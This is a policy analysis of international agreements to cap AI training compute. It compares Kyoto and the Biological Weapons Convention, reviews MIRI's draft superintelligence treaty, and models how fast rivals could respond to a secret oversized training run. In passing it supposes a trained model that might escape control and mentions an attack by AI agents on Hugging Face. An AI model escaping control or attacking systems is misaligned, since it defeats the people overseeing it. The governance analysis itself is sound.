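Kyoto did have a penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. But a country could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving the treaty, as Canada did. Everyone could see that Canada had missed its target, but that did not make it comply.

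The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, so on paper it requires much more of states than the Kyoto Protocol does. But it has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

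The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions publicly the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the programme continued. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

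The same ban required less change from the United States, which had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, than from the Soviet Union, which would have had to close a programme it valued. A training cap could be just as uneven if one country was about to exceed it and the other was not. The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, since a project with tens of thousands of employees stayed mostly hidden for about 15 years.

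In half a century, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have added little to it beyond voluntary exchanges of information. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention could already support a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but says governments will probably find it hard to agree even on that.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

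In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that takes nearly the opposite approach to the sovereignty-respecting designs. It demands a great deal and threatens severe penalties. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build such systems safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out these main limits:

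| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
| Research on much better training methods or more efficient AI chips | Monitored or banned |
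| Selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty | Normally refused |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 used in the earlier examples, and dozens of models already exceed it. A well-funded university laboratory might own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips could reach the level that needs approval in about a week, and the banned level in two years.

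Under the draft, inspectors would continuously check how the declared chips were being used, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. A state that broke the limits would normally face sanctions before any military strikes. The draft is at least consistent with the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments need stronger punishment.

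The authors think that a lesser treaty would fail. They expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not stop anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A cap on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improved, even at the fairly slow rate the authors assume, threefold a year. Progress can also come suddenly. The authors cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

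They also oppose waiting for clearer evidence of danger. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive checks. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against taking smaller steps first. The November version is more flexible and describes a path that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then moves to advance notice of large training runs. It mainly objects to stopping at those steps.

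How convincing this is depends partly on how likely one thinks extinction is. The authors say that even a 10% chance would justify the treaty, but a government that put the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably disagree. The argument about algorithms does not depend on that estimate.

### Who would sign it?

MIRI admits that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to its proposed treaty, which would end the American lead, hurt a very valuable industry and risk leaks through inspections. It argues that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Such shifts do happen, but they are hard to plan for. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss of a sort, and it has not led either government to propose a cap.

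Other countries would have their own reasons to refuse. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would control any change to it, and either country's inspectors could stop a medium-sized training run anywhere in the treaty's territory. The proposal predicts that most states would join because of American and Chinese influence, the promise of access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. These terms and pressures would confirm the fears of any government that already resents the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

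The paper concedes that the draft treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that continuing without a treaty is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair point about companies, but it does not answer the complaint that the treaty would put two governments above all the others.

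MIRI's draft treaty requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection and for a finding that a country has broken the treaty. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Routine monitoring would continue at declared facilities, and each country could still use its own intelligence. Each could also sabotage or strike a site without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. So even under MIRI's treaty, enforcement between the two leading powers would be decentralised.

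### A secret run at five times the limit

Suppose two rivals adopt a milder design and cap training at 10^26 FLOP. Each enforces the cap through its own regulator, keeps a registry of chips and admits the other's inspectors on agreed terms. No court or council has authority over them. If one cheats, the other may suspend its own duties, and chip suppliers will stop deliveries.

Suppose one party then secretly trains a model with 5 x 10^26 FLOP, using chips it already owns. With the type of chip assumed earlier, this takes about 14.5 million chip-days, so 72,000 chips could do it in 200 days while drawing about 100 megawatts. That many chips would provide less than 3% of the computing power that China's developers are thought to have, and a much smaller share of what United States developers have.

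All the durations below are assumptions, counted from the first day of the secret run.

| Step | Assumed duration | Complete by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival becomes suspicious | 60 days | Day 60 |
| It asks for an explanation and gets inspectors in | 15 days | Day 75 |
| The two sides argue about the evidence | 30 days | Day 105 |
| The rival suspends its duties and suppliers cut off chips | 15 days | Day 120 |

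Suspicion might begin with an infrared image of a warm, undeclared building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centre equipment, since such a building needs many specialised parts besides chips. The 15 days for the next step are close to the time allowed under the chemical weapons rules, which give 10 days to answer a request for clarification and another 108 hours for access. The inspectors find the chips, but the accused government says they are serving customers. A joint commission examines the records for a month without agreeing, and the rival decides to act.

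Whether day 120 is early enough depends on the danger. If the model itself might escape control, breakout time ends when training ends, on day 200, which is 80 days after the response begins. But the response does not itself stop the run, so the penalties must still be enough to make the cheat's government halt it.

If the danger is a decisive lead, the rival has more time. If the cheat's training run takes 200 days and it then needs to have the model to itself for 180 days before its advantage becomes decisive, its breakout time is 380 days. A rival that starts a matching run on day 120 with the same number of chips finishes on day 320, with 60 days to spare. When both sides train equally fast, the cheat's lead equals the time the rival took to respond, which here is 120 days.

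### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same. The response can prevent a dangerous model only if it starts before the secret run ends. It prevents a decisive lead if the last column stays below 180 days.

| Change | Response starts | Secret run ends | Rival's run ends | Cheat's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 120 | Day 200 | Day 320 | 120 days |
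| Suspicion takes 150 days | Day 210 | Day 200 | Day 410 | 210 days |
| The dispute lasts 18 months | Day 630 | Day 200 | Day 830 | 630 days |
| Suspension needs 90 days instead of 15 | Day 195 | Day 200 | Day 395 | 195 days |
| The rival needs 90 days to prepare its run | Day 120 | Day 200 | Day 410 | 210 days |
| The rival has half as many chips | Day 120 | Day 200 | Day 520 | 320 days |
| Both sides use twice as many chips | Day 120 | Day 100 | Day 220 | 120 days |
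| The cheat must first build a data centre, in 120 days | Day 120 | Day 320 | Day 320 | None |

The design works best against a state without enough chips. If that state must first build a data center, the response begins as the building is finished, even at the record construction speed that Finke reports. Suppliers that deliver chips in batches could then withhold the rest, leaving much of the building empty. This is the only case in the table in which the chip cut-off might prevent the run rather than punish it.

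Several of the failures against a state that already has the chips come from slow procedures. Downs and colleagues say a WTO panel takes eighteen months to finish its work, which they considered a great improvement. The Vienna Convention normally requires roughly 90 days' notice before a state suspends a treaty. Shorter deadlines would fix both delays, and letting a party prepare its own training run during the dispute would save another 90 days.

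Other failures are beyond the negotiators' control. No deadline can make a rival suspicious sooner or give it more chips. Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to be decisive, but if 90 days were enough, the design would fail even with every other assumption unchanged.

A matching run also doesn't help if the danger is loss of control, so the outcome depends on what the cheating government does between day 120 and day 200. A government that began the run for commercial advantage might well stop once it was caught, but one that believed it was 80 days from a decisive advantage probably would not.

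### The response has to get faster

Both sides would keep buying chips under the cap. If a country's computing power doubled every six months and it hid the same share of its chips, a run that took 200 days when the agreement took effect would take less than 120 days within five months. That would eliminate the 80-day margin in the example in less time than it takes to set up the offices for most treaties.

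*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, finds that the pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. The model assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it cheats at month 24, it needs only 5.74 months. The leader therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, and must pay for more monitoring to deter a breach. After 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

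Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If the two countries also do matched safety research that each can verify, the original 18.9 months becomes 25.5. All of these periods are well short of the five-year cap that Finke proposes. They come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of each change matters more than the exact number of months. The model also leaves out what monitoring reveals to a rival, which would probably make cooperation harder. Gan puts the initial catch-up time at 4.4 months for a follower with as much compute as the leader, so a 120-day response would finish about two weeks before the follower caught up.

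Even under the short deadlines in MIRI's draft agreement, a state could finish a prohibited training run before inspectors arrive. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has agreed. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 hidden H100s could train a model at five times the draft's limit in about six days. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size beforehand. It is less sure that anyone would notice a run on 1,000 chips, which would take about 58 days.

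The draft's main protection is its low limit. A model trained with five times the permitted compute would have used about as much as DeepSeek-R1, which is already in wide use, so the other parties could discover the breach late and still have time to act before anyone trained something much more dangerous. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would leave them far less time. Lowering the limit would give them more, but more governments would have to give up models they already have, so fewer would sign.
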